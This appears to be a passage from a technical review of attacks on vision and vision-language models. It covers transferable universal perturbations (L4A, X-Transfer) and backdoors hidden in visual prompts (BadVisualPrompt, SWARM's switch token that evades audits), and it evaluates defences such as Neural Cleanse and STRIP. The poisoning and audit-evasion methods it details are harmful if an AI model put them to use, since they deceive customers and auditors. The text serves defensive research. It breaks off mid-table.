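A pattern's strength on its own dataset was a poor guide to its strength on others. On the ResNet-101, the basic L4A pattern caused errors on 37% of ImageNet images and 67% on the other datasets, compared with 88% and 44% for the original method. An adversarial visual prompt trained to maximise classification loss works through the final predictions, as the original method does, so it may also transfer poorly. This is uncertain because an improved version of the original method was the best competitor on both SimCLRv2 networks.

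Ban and Dong attribute L4A's advantage to closer agreement between the gradients from different images, an idea close to the one Zheng and colleagues used for reprogramming. The average cosine similarity between consecutive gradients on the ResNet-101 was 0.61 for L4A and 0.002 for the original method. Gradients that agree on ImageNet images are more likely to agree on other images. But of the seven other attacks compared, the one that transferred best had the lowest similarity of all (0.0008), so gradient agreement cannot be the whole explanation.

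#### Differences between datasets

The error rates behind these averages vary widely by dataset. For the MoCo backbone, the error rate under L4A ranged from 5.1% on SVHN, a set of house numbers, to 89.0% on a set of aircraft models. It was 39.2% on CIFAR-10 and 83.1% on CIFAR-100. The original method did slightly better than L4A on SVHN and on a set of bird species, and worse on the other eight datasets. SVHN was still vulnerable to another attack, which was weaker on average but caused a 41.7% error rate on that dataset.

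Some column labels in Ban and Dong's results seem to be mixed up, so some of their figures for individual datasets need caution. The paper reports error rates of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.0% on STL10 for the vision transformer. Both datasets have ten equally common classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would be wrong only 90% of the time. For one version of the attack on the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50, the main results list error rates of 69.4% for aircraft, 95.0% for birds and 85.1% for house numbers. An ablation lists the same three numbers in a different order, with 95.0% for aircraft, 85.1% for birds and 69.4% for house numbers. The MoCo results show no such contradiction, and the averages don't depend on the labels.

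Fine-tuning a model for longer to gain the last point or two of clean accuracy may also make it less robust to the attack. After five rounds of training on STL10, one model scored 95.4% on clean images and 55.0% under attack. By round 19, its clean accuracy had risen to 97.0%, but its accuracy under attack had dropped to 29.0%.

Ban and Dong tested adversarial training as a defence. Using it during fine-tuning cut the ResNet-50's average error rate under L4A from 78% to 30%. Much of that 30% was probably ordinary mistakes, since the error rate was 22% even under the weakest attack. Adversarial pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning was much less effective, with a 69% error rate, although in that test the attacker built the perturbation on the robust backbone.

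None of these victim models had a frozen backbone. Freezing keeps the lower layers from changing, which removes the obstacle L4A was designed to get around. This is a reason to expect the attack to work on prompted models, but the prompt also changes the input to those layers, and Ban and Dong did not test prompted models.

### X-Transfer

The attacker in Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, doesn't even have the victim's backbone. Many organisations have released their own CLIP encoders, and the attacker optimises one pattern against a collection of these surrogates in the hope that it will fool others. The objective is to make the encoder's representation of an image as different as possible from its representation of the same image with the pattern added:

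$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th surrogate's image encoder and sim measures similarity. No colour value may change by more than 12/255 (about 0.047), which is close to Ban and Dong's limit.

#### How it selects surrogates

Taking gradients through dozens of large encoders at every step is expensive. Huang and colleagues assembled pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and used only 4, 8 and 16 of them per step, respectively. To choose them, they borrowed a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines to keep playing. Each encoder gets the score

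$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity that remains under attack, $n_i$ is how often the encoder has come up so far, and $n$ is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that the pattern does not yet fool. The second favours encoders that the algorithm has rarely tried.

Suppose the algorithm has made 100 selections. Encoder A has been selected 40 times and has an average similarity of 0.3, so its score is 0.3 + 0.48 = 0.78. Encoder B has also been selected 40 times, but its average similarity is still 0.6, so it scores 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08. Encoder C has an average similarity of only 0.1 but has been selected just four times, so it scores 0.1 + 1.52 = 1.62. The algorithm picks C first, to check that it really is fooled, and then B.

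The selection rule matters less than the size of the pool. With 16 encoders, average success was 69.2% with this rule and 66.9% with random selection, compared with 48.4% for a single fixed surrogate. Rotating through the encoders, one per step, took 0.3 GPU-days and worked about as well as using all 16 at once, which took 8.0 GPU-days.

#### Results by dataset

Huang and colleagues define attack success rate as the relative loss of accuracy, so if accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the rate is 75%. They tested each pattern on nine CLIP encoders that were not in any of the pools, and the table gives the average. The "best earlier attack" column shows the highest result from any earlier method for each dataset, and its last row shows the highest average for a single method.

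| Dataset | Best earlier attack | One surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 72.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 88.3% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Food-101 | 51.3% | 49.9% | 74.8% | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 89.3% | 88.6% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 40.4% | 31.2% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 39.2% | 26.3% | 52.1% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
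| STL10 | 28.2% | 19.2% | 46.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 37.9% | 27.6% | 50.7% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

The patterns came from ImageNet images, yet the one from the largest pool was more effective on six of the seven other datasets than on ImageNet. The choice of images affected success much less than the choice of surrogate encoders. When Huang and colleagues made a pattern with COCO photographs instead, average success fell only from 69.2% to 65.4%, with the largest drop on STL10, from 46.8% to 37.3%.

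*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) raises a common objection to transfer results, which is that most evaluations let the attacker know the target's training dataset and list of labels. X-Transfer's results answer this objection, because its objective uses no labels and the COCO test shows that the attacker can use an unrelated set of photographs.

#### Other models and tasks

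The pattern from the largest pool also disrupted models that describe images or answer questions about them. On COCO photographs, the caption score fell by 64.1% for BLIP-2, 53.3% for OpenFlamingo-3B, 29.6% for LLaVA-7B and 28.6% for MiniGPT-4. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, accuracy fell by 67.3% for BLIP-2 but only 4.0% for MiniGPT-4. Larger pools usually strengthened the attack, but MiniGPT-4's drop on VizWiz was smaller than with either smaller pool.

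BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of image encoder, and so do LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. How much a pattern lowers accuracy therefore depends on both the encoder and what comes after it. The same may hold for prompted models that share a backbone but have different prompts and label mappings.

Huang and colleagues also made targeted patterns, which push every image towards a sentence the attacker chooses. Average success over the eight datasets was 80.4%, with 100% on CIFAR-10 and 57.2% on ImageNet. They added the attacker's sentence to each dataset's list of classes so that every dataset had the same target. A victim's own list would seldom contain that sentence, so the 80.4% average is weak evidence of whether an attacker can choose among the victim's real classes.

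### Accuracy drops and chance levels

Success rates from different datasets are hard to compare because chance accuracy depends on the number of classes. A model whose predictions are unrelated to the image still gets 10% right on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, but only 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The table compares two attacks that reduce accuracy to chance with two that reduce it only partway. The clean accuracies of 90% and 70% are hypothetical.

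| | 10 classes, destroyed | 100 classes, destroyed | 10 classes, damaged | 100 classes, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | 10% | 1% | 50% | 30% |
| Drop in points | 80 | 69 | 40 | 40 |
| Relative drop | 88.9% | 98.6% | 44.4% | 57.1% |
| Error rate under attack | 90% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 58.0% |

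In the first two columns, neither model retains any ability, yet the drop in points makes the ten-class attack look stronger and the relative drop makes it look weaker. The last row removes the effect of chance. With clean accuracy $a$, accuracy under attack $b$ and $K$ equally common classes, it is

$$\frac{a-b}{a-1/K}$$

If some classes are more common than others, the share of the most common class should replace $1/K$, since a model that always predicts that class would have that accuracy.

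X-Transfer's best results were 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.8% on CIFAR-100. With the clean accuracies from the example, a model that failed completely would give scores of 88.9% and 98.6%. Both results are within about 1.5 points of those ceilings, so the pattern was almost equally destructive on the two datasets despite the ten-point gap. Consistent with this, the pattern made OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 label 88% of CIFAR-10 images as ships and 99% of CIFAR-100 images as rays.

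A difference in chance level cannot explain why success was only 57.1% on STL10 but 87.6% on CIFAR-10, because both datasets have ten classes, nine of which match. Resolution may be the cause. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and STL10 images are 96, so the enlarged CIFAR-10 images contain less detail to interfere with the pattern. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Ban and Dong's error rates need a second correction because they also include the errors the model makes on clean images. With their SimCLRv2 ResNet-50, an attack that had no effect would score 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and 16.0% on CIFAR-100. The formula also corrects for this, because it subtracts the accuracy under attack from the clean accuracy.

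### From full-image patterns to borders and patches

The toy linear classifier from the section on borders shows how a faint change to the whole picture compares with a bold border. Its maypole class had weights of +0.002 or −0.002 on every border value. If the weights on the picture have the same size, a perturbation of 12/255 on all 150,528 values can raise the maypole score by

$$150{,}528 \times \tfrac{12}{255} \times 0.002 \approx 14.2$$

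A five-pixel border covering the picture's edge has 13,140 values. Setting the half with positive weights to 1 and the rest to 0 contributes 13.1. In this model, a nearly invisible change to the whole picture therefore has about the same effect as a visible five-pixel border, and the 30-pixel border of an ordinary pixel prompt lets an attacker have a much larger effect than either study's budget allowed.

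Huang and colleagues tested a shape closer to a prompt, a patch that covers part of every image. They learned the pattern $\Delta$ together with a mask $m$ that sets where it appears and how opaque it is:

$$x' = m\odot\Delta + (1-m)\odot x$$

A penalty keeps the mask small. Averaged over the same eight datasets and nine unseen encoders, the patch's success was 49.9% with the pool of 16, 55.9% with 32 and 96.0% with 64. Huang and colleagues also weakened the size penalty for the larger pools, so the last jump may be due to a bigger patch rather than the bigger pool. The patch from the pool of 64 is still the best available evidence that a visible harmful pattern can work across datasets. Its success ranged from 88.6% on CIFAR-10, which is about the ceiling there, to 99.9% on ImageNet.

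The shape makes the greatest difference against defences. Huang and colleagues tried their patterns on FARE and TeCoA, two CLIP encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 2/255. They also tested a third kind of pattern, with a penalty on its overall ($\ell_2$) size but no cap on the change to any single value.

| Pattern | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| Full image, at most 12/255 per value | 13.4% | 6.6% |
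| Full image, penalty on overall size | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Adversarial training protected both encoders against the faint pattern, even at six times the strength used in training, but did almost nothing against the patch. The patch result matches Elsayed and colleagues' finding that an adversarially trained network was as easy to reprogram as an ordinary one. The low figures in the first row may overstate the protection, because Huang and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack that included robust encoders among its surrogates.

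A single patch, like a single faint perturbation, seems able to lower accuracy on many datasets, and a single border probably can too. L4A's first-layer loss is less likely to work for borders. In a convolutional network, each early filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels, so a border can raise the filters' outputs near the edge of the image but not around the object in the middle.

Unlike a full-image pattern, an attacker's border also depends on its position. A victim who crops incoming pictures may cut the border off. If the victim uses a border prompt, it may overlap the attacker's border and partly cancel it. The design of Wu and colleagues would instead shrink the attacked picture and move the attacker's border inwards. Shrinking could greatly weaken a thin border, as it did when Żołna and colleagues shrank the border and picture together.

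## A backdoor hidden in a pixel prompt

*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, by Hai Huang, Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues, describes BadVisualPrompt, an attack that hides a backdoor in a pixel prompt. The prompt works normally unless a small trigger appears in the image.

The attacker Huang, Zhao and colleagues consider is a company that optimises prompts for customers. The customer uploads labelled images, and the company trains a prompt for a public backbone and sends it back. Such a service is plausible because good prompts take effort to make. Wu, Wen and colleagues, in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, call a prompt that generalises well a valuable asset. The company controls the whole training process and chooses the prompt's shape and position, but unlike the attacker in *BadBone*, it does not alter the backbone. Huang, Zhao and colleagues left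 out token prompts because those add parameters to the model that the customer audits, though Yang, Bai and colleagues, in *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, hid a backdoor in an extra token.

### How the provider poisons the prompt

The provider copies 5% of the customer's training images, stamps the trigger on each copy and changes its label to the target class $t$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that makes 2,500 poisoned copies. The provider then trains the prompt on the clean and poisoned images together. With $\delta$ for the prompt, $f_\theta$ for the frozen backbone, $m$ for the label mapping and $T(x)$ for an image with the trigger on it, the training solves

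$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{clean}}}\, \ell\big(m(f_\theta(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{poison}}}\, \ell\big(m(f_\theta(T(x)+\delta)),\, t\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary prompt-training loss, which keeps the prompt useful. The second trains the prompt to make the model classify triggered images as the target class. Each term is an average over its own images, so at the default setting of $\lambda = 1$ the 2,500 poisoned images carry as much total weight as the 50,000 clean ones.

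The prompt is the 30-pixel border of Bahng and colleagues. The trigger is a small patch of black and white pixels in the bottom right corner, one-sixteenth as wide and as tall as the image. It measures 2 by 2 pixels on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and 14 by 14 after the image is enlarged to 224 pixels. There it covers 0.4% of the image and lies entirely under the border.

Like adversarial reprogramming, a prompt backdoor needs a non-linear network, because the trigger would change a linear network's output by the same amount whatever the prompt. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 1 from the picture, −5 from a clean prompt and 3 from the trigger. Its total is −4 without the trigger and −1 with it, so it outputs zero in both cases. If a poisoned prompt contributes −2 instead, the totals are −1 and 2, and the unit responds only to triggered images. Training on the two-term loss searches for a border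 that makes many units behave this way.

### Results on three datasets

Huang, Zhao and colleagues attacked four backbones: ResNet-50 and CLIP, which appeared in earlier sections, BiT-M, and a ResNeXt. BiT-M is a ResNet-50 trained on a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images. The ResNeXt, another convolutional network, was trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. The target classes were "automobile" for CIFAR-10, "forest" for the satellite images of EuroSAT and the digit 1 for the house numbers of SVHN. The table gives clean accuracy first with a prompt that has no backdoor, then with a backdoored one.

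| Backbone | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.99% → 54.75% | 79.63% → 79.33% | 60.95% → 59.91% |
| BiT-M | 61.91% → 62.45% | 85.72% → 86.22% | 69.43% → 70.99% |
| Instagram ResNeXt | 64.22% → 63.07% | 84.96% → 85.96% | 72.02% → 68.80% |
| CLIP | 92.94% → 92.95% | 96.91% → 96.46% | 90.88% → 90.34% |

Attack success, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, was at least 99.5% in all twelve cases and 99.94% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. With a prompt without the backdoor, it was about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 20% on SVHN, which roughly reflects how common the target class is. Clean accuracy rose in five of the twelve cases and fell by more than about one point in only two, so most of these changes are probably ordinary variation between training runs.

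The ResNet-50 result is weaker evidence of a practical threat than the CLIP result, because few customers would want a prompt that gets 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images wrong, even if it had no backdoor. Bahng and colleagues reached 87.7% accuracy on the same dataset by training one linear layer on ResNet-50's features, and 94.1% by fine-tuning the whole network. With CLIP, the backdoored prompt scored 92.95% on clean images and sent 99.99% of triggered ones to the target class, so the attack doesn't depend on a weak model.

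One prompt can also hold several backdoors. In another test, triggers at the bottom left, bottom centre and bottom right each made the model predict a different target class, with 2% of the training images poisoned for each trigger. Average success was above 95% in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was ResNet-50 on EuroSAT, at 78.47%, where one of the three backdoors worked on only 47.11% of images. That backdoor's target class had the fewest training images, 1,600.

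The attack usually needs a lower poisoning rate than the standard 5%, as success levelled off below 3% in most cases. Very small triggers were less reliable, especially with CLIP, and their success depended heavily on the pattern. On EuroSAT, a black and white trigger of 2 by 2 pixels succeeded on 13.80% of images, while an all-white trigger of the same size succeeded on 98.65%.

### Distance between trigger and prompt

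The trigger's position matters a lot when the backdoor is in a visual prompt, but hardly matters in ordinary backdoor attacks, which change the model's weights. When Huang, Zhao and colleagues moved the trigger to the centre of CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded far less often for every backbone except CLIP.

To measure the effect, they moved a larger trigger (28 by 28 pixels after resizing) along the diagonal from the top left corner and trained a new prompt for each position. They repeated this for three prompt shapes, which were the border, a 30 by 224 pixel stripe and an 80 by 80 pixel square patch. They defined distance as the smallest gap, in pixels, between the trigger and the prompt.

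| Prompt | Distance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Border | 0 (full overlap) | 100.00% |
| Border | 0 (slight overlap) | 99.95% |
| Border | 26 | 84.08% |
| Border | 54 | 17.76% |
| Stripe | 0 | 99.93% |
| Stripe | 19 | 68.07% |
| Stripe | 68 | 19.48% |
| Patch | 0 | 99.98% |
| Patch | 18 | 21.64% |

Overlap makes no difference, but a gap of 54 pixels nearly disables the border's backdoor. Clean accuracy with the border stayed between 52% and 55% at every position, so the distance harmed only the backdoor. The smallest gap can't be the whole explanation, because the border's backdoor still worked on 84% of images at 26 pixels, while the square patch's had already failed at 18. Near a corner, the border runs past the trigger on two sides and has many more pixels close to it.

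The design of the networks probably explains this, but the experiments did not test it. BiT-M, ResNet-50 and the Instagram model are convolutional, so each early filter covers a small neighbourhood. If the trigger is near the edge, a filter there receives both the trigger and the border, and its output can depend on the combination. Signals from a central trigger combine with those from the border only in later layers. The CLIP model was a vision transformer, in which any patch can affect any other from the first layer.

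A provider might want a central trigger anyway, because a trigger that works only near the edge is easier to find and remove. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, enlarging the trigger to 8 by 8 original pixels, or poisoning 15% of the data, raised the success of a central trigger to only about 33%. A larger $\lambda$ raised it further but greatly reduced clean accuracy.

Learning the trigger worked better. The provider updates the prompt twice on the full loss, then updates the trigger's pixels once on the second term, and repeats this cycle 100 times, which roughly doubles the training time. With a central trigger of 4 by 4 original pixels, attack success on CIFAR-10 reached 99.94% for CLIP, 96.40% for BiT-M, 92.96% for the Instagram model and 61.56% for ResNet-50. Some of ResNet-50's 61.56% isn't due to the backdoor, since the learned trigger sent 26.60% of images to the target class even with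 a prompt that had no backdoor. A trigger optimised this way is partly a universal perturbation, which changes the model's predictions whether or not the prompt is backdoored.

### Neural Cleanse

Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested seven defences. Neural Cleanse looks the most practical for a customer, who can run it with just the prompted model and some clean images. Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class. Making a model classify every image as "cat" normally takes a large change to the images, but if "cat" is the backdoor's target, a change the size of the trigger is enough. The method therefore looks for a class that needs an unusually small change.

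The defender takes each class $t$ in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends images of all the other classes to it. A pattern $\Delta$ holds the patch's colours, and a mask $m$ (here not the label mapping) sets how far the patch replaces the image at each pixel, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$,

$$x'_{ij} = (1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}$$

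Writing $F$ for the whole prompted model, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(F(x'),\, t\big) + \mu \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term makes the patch effective, and the second keeps it small by penalising $\lVert m\rVert_1$, the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The defender adjusts $\mu$ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

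The search gives one mask size per class, and the last step is to decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Suppose a model has five classes with mask sizes of 20, 56, 60, 62 and 70. The median is 60, and the distances from it are 40, 4, 0, 2 and 10. The median distance is 4. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 5.93. The class with the smallest mask has an anomaly index of 40/5.93 = 6.7. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when the index is above 2, so it would report one here.

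If the smallest mask had been 50 instead of 20, its distance from the median would be 10 and its index 1.7. The model would pass as clean, even though the search had found the backdoor and its mask was the smallest. The result depends on how much the clean classes' mask sizes vary as well as on the trigger.

In their own tests, Wang and colleagues obtained an index above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. But on road signs, the method stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, or once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor. BadVisualPrompt's standard attack uses a far smaller trigger and one target class, so neither limit explains what happened with prompts.

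Huang, Zhao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 prompts. With an anomaly index threshold of 2, it missed many of the backdoors on the three vision models and gave many false alarms on CLIP. One reconstructed patch was in the correct corner but had an index of only 1.82, while another had an index of 3.73 but was in the wrong place. The index and the patch were inconsistent in this way about half the time. With only five prompts of each kind, a single prompt changes a detection rate by 20 percentage points, but a customer could hardly rely on a test that is so often right for the wrong reason.

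False alarms are a known weakness of the method. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that a reconstructed trigger can work almost perfectly for a class that nobody poisoned, because universal perturbations exist for clean classes too. The method may also miss more backdoors in weak models. A prompted ResNet-50 that misclassifies 45% of CIFAR-10 images probably has many images close to a decision boundary. Even clean classes may therefore need only small masks, so a real trigger would stand out less. Neural Cleanse is still a standard test, but it also failed to find a backdoor in a vision transformer's weights, according to *DF-LoGiT* (2026).

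### Detectors trained on example prompts

Two other defences found nearly every backdoor. One of them, MNTD, trains a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs on a set of query images, which are also tuned during training. Huang, Zhao and colleagues trained 340 backdoored and 340 clean prompts for CLIP on CIFAR-10, varying the poisoning rate and the trigger's size and position. They trained the detector on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random backdoored prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 1.0; guessing would give 0.5. When the detector was trained only on backdoors with a trigger in the bottom right corner and tested on triggers elsewhere, its AUC was 0.995.

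The other detector, which they designed themselves, examines the prompt directly. They place the prompt on a black image and feed it to a small network with four convolutional layers, which classifies the prompt as clean or backdoored. It was 100% accurate in both tests. Heatmaps show that the detector used evidence from all over a clean prompt but from a few small areas of a backdoored one. Those areas didn't match the trigger's position, so a customer who inspected only the border near a suspected trigger could miss the evidence.

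The detector needs many prompts because each training example is a whole prompt, even though thousands of images are used to train it. Two clean borders trained from different random starts will differ in many of their 69,840 adjustable values, so the detector has to learn which differences are ordinary and which come from poisoning. With few training prompts, accuracy varied widely between repeated runs, and stable results required about 60.

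Training one prompt on a cluster with A100 GPUs took about 7 hours for CIFAR-10, 11 for SVHN and 3 for EuroSAT. Sixty CIFAR-10 prompts would take 420 hours if trained one after another. A customer with enough computing power for that could train a clean prompt in 7 hours and wouldn't need the service, which is why Huang, Zhao and colleagues consider both detectors impractical.

That objection applies to a single customer, but an independent auditor might avoid it by building one detector and using it for many customers. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) proposes such an audit for a different kind of prompt-tuned CLIP model, and it reconstructs triggers from unlabelled images unrelated to the task. For pixel prompts, the work saved would depend on whether a detector trained on CIFAR-10 prompts also recognises poisoned prompts for other datasets and backbones, which the BadVisualPrompt experiments did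 not test. The experiments also did not test the detectors against an adaptive attack, such as a provider adding a third term to the loss to make a poisoned prompt resemble a clean one.

### Screening each image

A customer can also check incoming images for triggers without changing the prompt. SentiNet uses a heatmap to find the area that most influenced the prediction, cuts it out and pastes it onto 100 clean images. If the model then gives the same answer for most of them, the area is probably a trigger. To avoid flagging an area that changes the answer only by covering up the picture, SentiNet also replaces the area's contents with random noise and measures the model's confidence.

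STRIP skips the heatmap. It blends the incoming image with each of 100 random clean images and measures how much the predictions vary. A blend of two ordinary photographs confuses the model, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target class. STRIP therefore rejects images whose predictions vary too little, as measured by their entropy. (The paper's appendix states this rule the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

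The table gives the share of triggered images that each method wrongly accepted. The fixed trigger was in the corner and the learned one in the centre.

| Defence and trigger | ResNet-50 | BiT-M | Instagram | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet, fixed | 0.00% | 8.30% | 1.00% | 35.20% |
| SentiNet, learned | 37.10% | 63.80% | 74.40% | 99.70% |
| STRIP, fixed | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.25% | 1.35% |
| STRIP, learned | 87.20% | 5.00% | 7.75% | 3.30% |

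In the fixed-trigger tests, SentiNet also rejected about 10% of clean images, a high rate for a working service. STRIP rejected less than 4% of clean images in every test. SentiNet accepted images containing the fixed trigger only when the heatmap failed to find the trigger.

STRIP did poorly on ResNet-50 because it relies on triggers being strong. The learned trigger worked on only 61.56% of images there, so the predictions varied enough to look normal. STRIP accepted 87.20% of triggered images. The attack had failed harmlessly on some of these, but such failures make up at most 38.44% of triggered images. If the test images were a typical sample, at least 48.76% of triggered images both passed the check and reached the target class.

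Huang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that they found no effective defence, which seems too harsh on STRIP. On CLIP, the only backbone whose prompt was accurate enough to use on CIFAR-10, STRIP stopped 96.70% of images carrying the learned trigger and rejected 1.15% of clean ones. Its main drawbacks are that it needs a hundred extra predictions per image and that a provider could deliberately weaken the trigger, though the effect of doing so on CLIP remains untested.

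### Removing the backdoor

The last two defences try to disable the backdoor without first detecting it. Fine-Pruning normally removes a network's least active neurons, but because the backbone is clean, Huang, Zhao and colleagues set the prompt's smallest values to zero, a few at a time. On the three vision models, attack success didn't fall much until they had zeroed more than 70% of the prompt, and by then clean accuracy was collapsing too.

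CLIP kept its accuracy even without the prompt, but removing the prompt works as a defence only where CLIP barely needs one. According to Bahng and colleagues, CLIP with written class descriptions alone scores 89.0% on CIFAR-10, but only 40.0% on EuroSAT and 5.1% on SVHN. On those last two datasets, a customer who discarded the prompt would lose most of the accuracy they bought it for.

DAPAS is meant to remove the trigger by passing every image through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild clean images from noisy ones. Attack success with the fixed trigger fell from 99.96% to zero on ResNet-50 and from 99.99% to 4.84% on CLIP. Clean accuracy also fell, from 54.24% to 16.57% on ResNet-50 and from 92.66% to 40.65% on CLIP. Training the autoencoder on the attacker's exact trigger hardly changed these figures, so the loss of accuracy comes mainly from rebuilding the image. With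 the learned trigger, the attack on CLIP still succeeded 53.42% of the time under DAPAS.

### Three datasets, but no transfer

The provider trained a new prompt for every dataset, using that dataset's images and one of its classes as the target. BadVisualPrompt's success on CIFAR-10, EuroSAT and SVHN therefore shows that the attack can be repeated on different datasets, but not that a backdoor prepared on one dataset works on another. Nobody tested whether the trigger still worked when the poisoned CIFAR-10 prompt was applied to images from a different source.

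In this scenario the provider doesn't need transfer, because every customer hands over the relevant data. Transfer would matter if someone published a ready-made prompt for others to use on their own images. *BadCLIP* (2024) comes closer to testing that case, but with CLIP prompts made of learned text context instead of pixels. It trains the prompt together with an image trigger and reports that the attack generalises well to unseen classes and other datasets.

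Even as replication, the three datasets cover a narrow range, since all have ten classes and small images (32 pixels wide in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 64 in EuroSAT). The evidence on defences is narrower still. Neural Cleanse and the two trained detectors were tested only on CIFAR-10 prompts, and the accuracy figures for DAPAS also match CIFAR-10. Fine-Pruning's result on CLIP shows that results from one dataset can mislead, because the same defence would ruin the model on SVHN.

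## Backdoors in the prompt tokens of vision transformers

Two attacks hide a backdoor in the prompt tokens of a vision transformer, which a customer might audit. SWARM adds a token only when the attacker wants to activate the backdoor, so anyone auditing the model at another time examines it without that token. VIPER replaces the fixed tokens with a small network that generates new ones for each image. The VIPER paper claims that removing the backdoor would also remove the accuracy the network adds.

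### SWARM's switch token

The attacker in SWARM is a cloud provider that trains the customer's prompt, as in BadVisualPrompt, but also hosts the finished model, so it can add or remove tokens at any time. Yang and colleagues train 50 ordinary tokens $P$ and one switch token $S$. The trigger $\delta$ is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes no colour value by more than 4/255.

In clean mode, the switch token is absent and the model should classify every image correctly, including images with the trigger. In backdoor mode, the switch token is present and the model should send triggered images to the target class $t$ while still classifying clean images correctly. Three losses train the model to do this. Writing $\ell(P,x,y)$ for the loss when the model with tokens $P$ classifies image $x$ and the desired answer is $y$, the clean loss is

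$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(P,\delta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\ell(P,x,y) + \ell(P,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

It trains the ordinary tokens to ignore the trigger, and also adjusts the trigger so that it is easy to ignore. The backdoor loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(S,\delta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\ell(P,S,x,y) + \ell(P,S,x+\delta,t)\big]$$

Here the ordinary tokens stay fixed, and only the switch token and the trigger change. The consistency loss compares $F$, the features that the model passes to its final layer, with and without the switch:

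$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(P,x) - F(P,S,x)\rVert_2$$

The consistency loss keeps the switch token from interfering with the classification of clean images. Without this loss, accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images in backdoor mode was 69.75% instead of 76.36%. Each training step first updates the ordinary tokens and the trigger using the clean loss, then updates the switch token and the trigger using the other two losses. In the second update, the consistency loss has 100 times the weight of the other loss.

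Yang and colleagues did not determine how a single token has so much effect, but attention is a plausible mechanism. At each layer, a token takes in information from the others in proportion to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is a score for how well the two match. The 196 image patches, classification token, 50 prompt tokens and switch token make 248 tokens in total. If all the scores are equal, the switch token receives 1/248 of a patch's attention, or 0.4%. If the trigger changes the patch so that the switch token's score is 7 higher than the rest, its share rises to $e^7/(e^7+247)$, or 82%. A token with almost no influence on clean images can therefore dominate the processing of triggered ones.

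### Accuracy in the two modes

Yang and colleagues tested SWARM on a ViT pretrained on the 14-million-image version of ImageNet, using 17 datasets from VTAB-1k. This benchmark provides 1,000 training images per task, of which they used 800 for training and 200 for validation. The table gives results for nine of the datasets and the average over all 17. Attack success is defined as for BadVisualPrompt and measured in backdoor mode.

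| Dataset | No attack | Clean mode | Clean mode, triggered images | Backdoor mode | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.27% | 76.41% | 76.38% | 76.36% | 96.96% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 83.89% | 84.32% | 84.01% | 82.63% | 96.58% |
| DTD (textures) | 65.90% | 63.67% | 63.99% | 62.11% | 95.11% |
| Flowers102 | 97.48% | 96.80% | 96.93% | 93.53% | 96.99% |
| SVHN | 68.76% | 67.84% | 68.81% | 67.72% | 96.05% |
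| SUN397 | 47.83% | 47.41% | 45.40% | 43.53% | 96.53% |
| EuroSAT | 92.96% | 92.09% | 91.30% | 91.94% | 96.52% |
| KITTI (driving scenes) | 66.38% | 69.20% | 62.59% | 65.96% | 98.87% |
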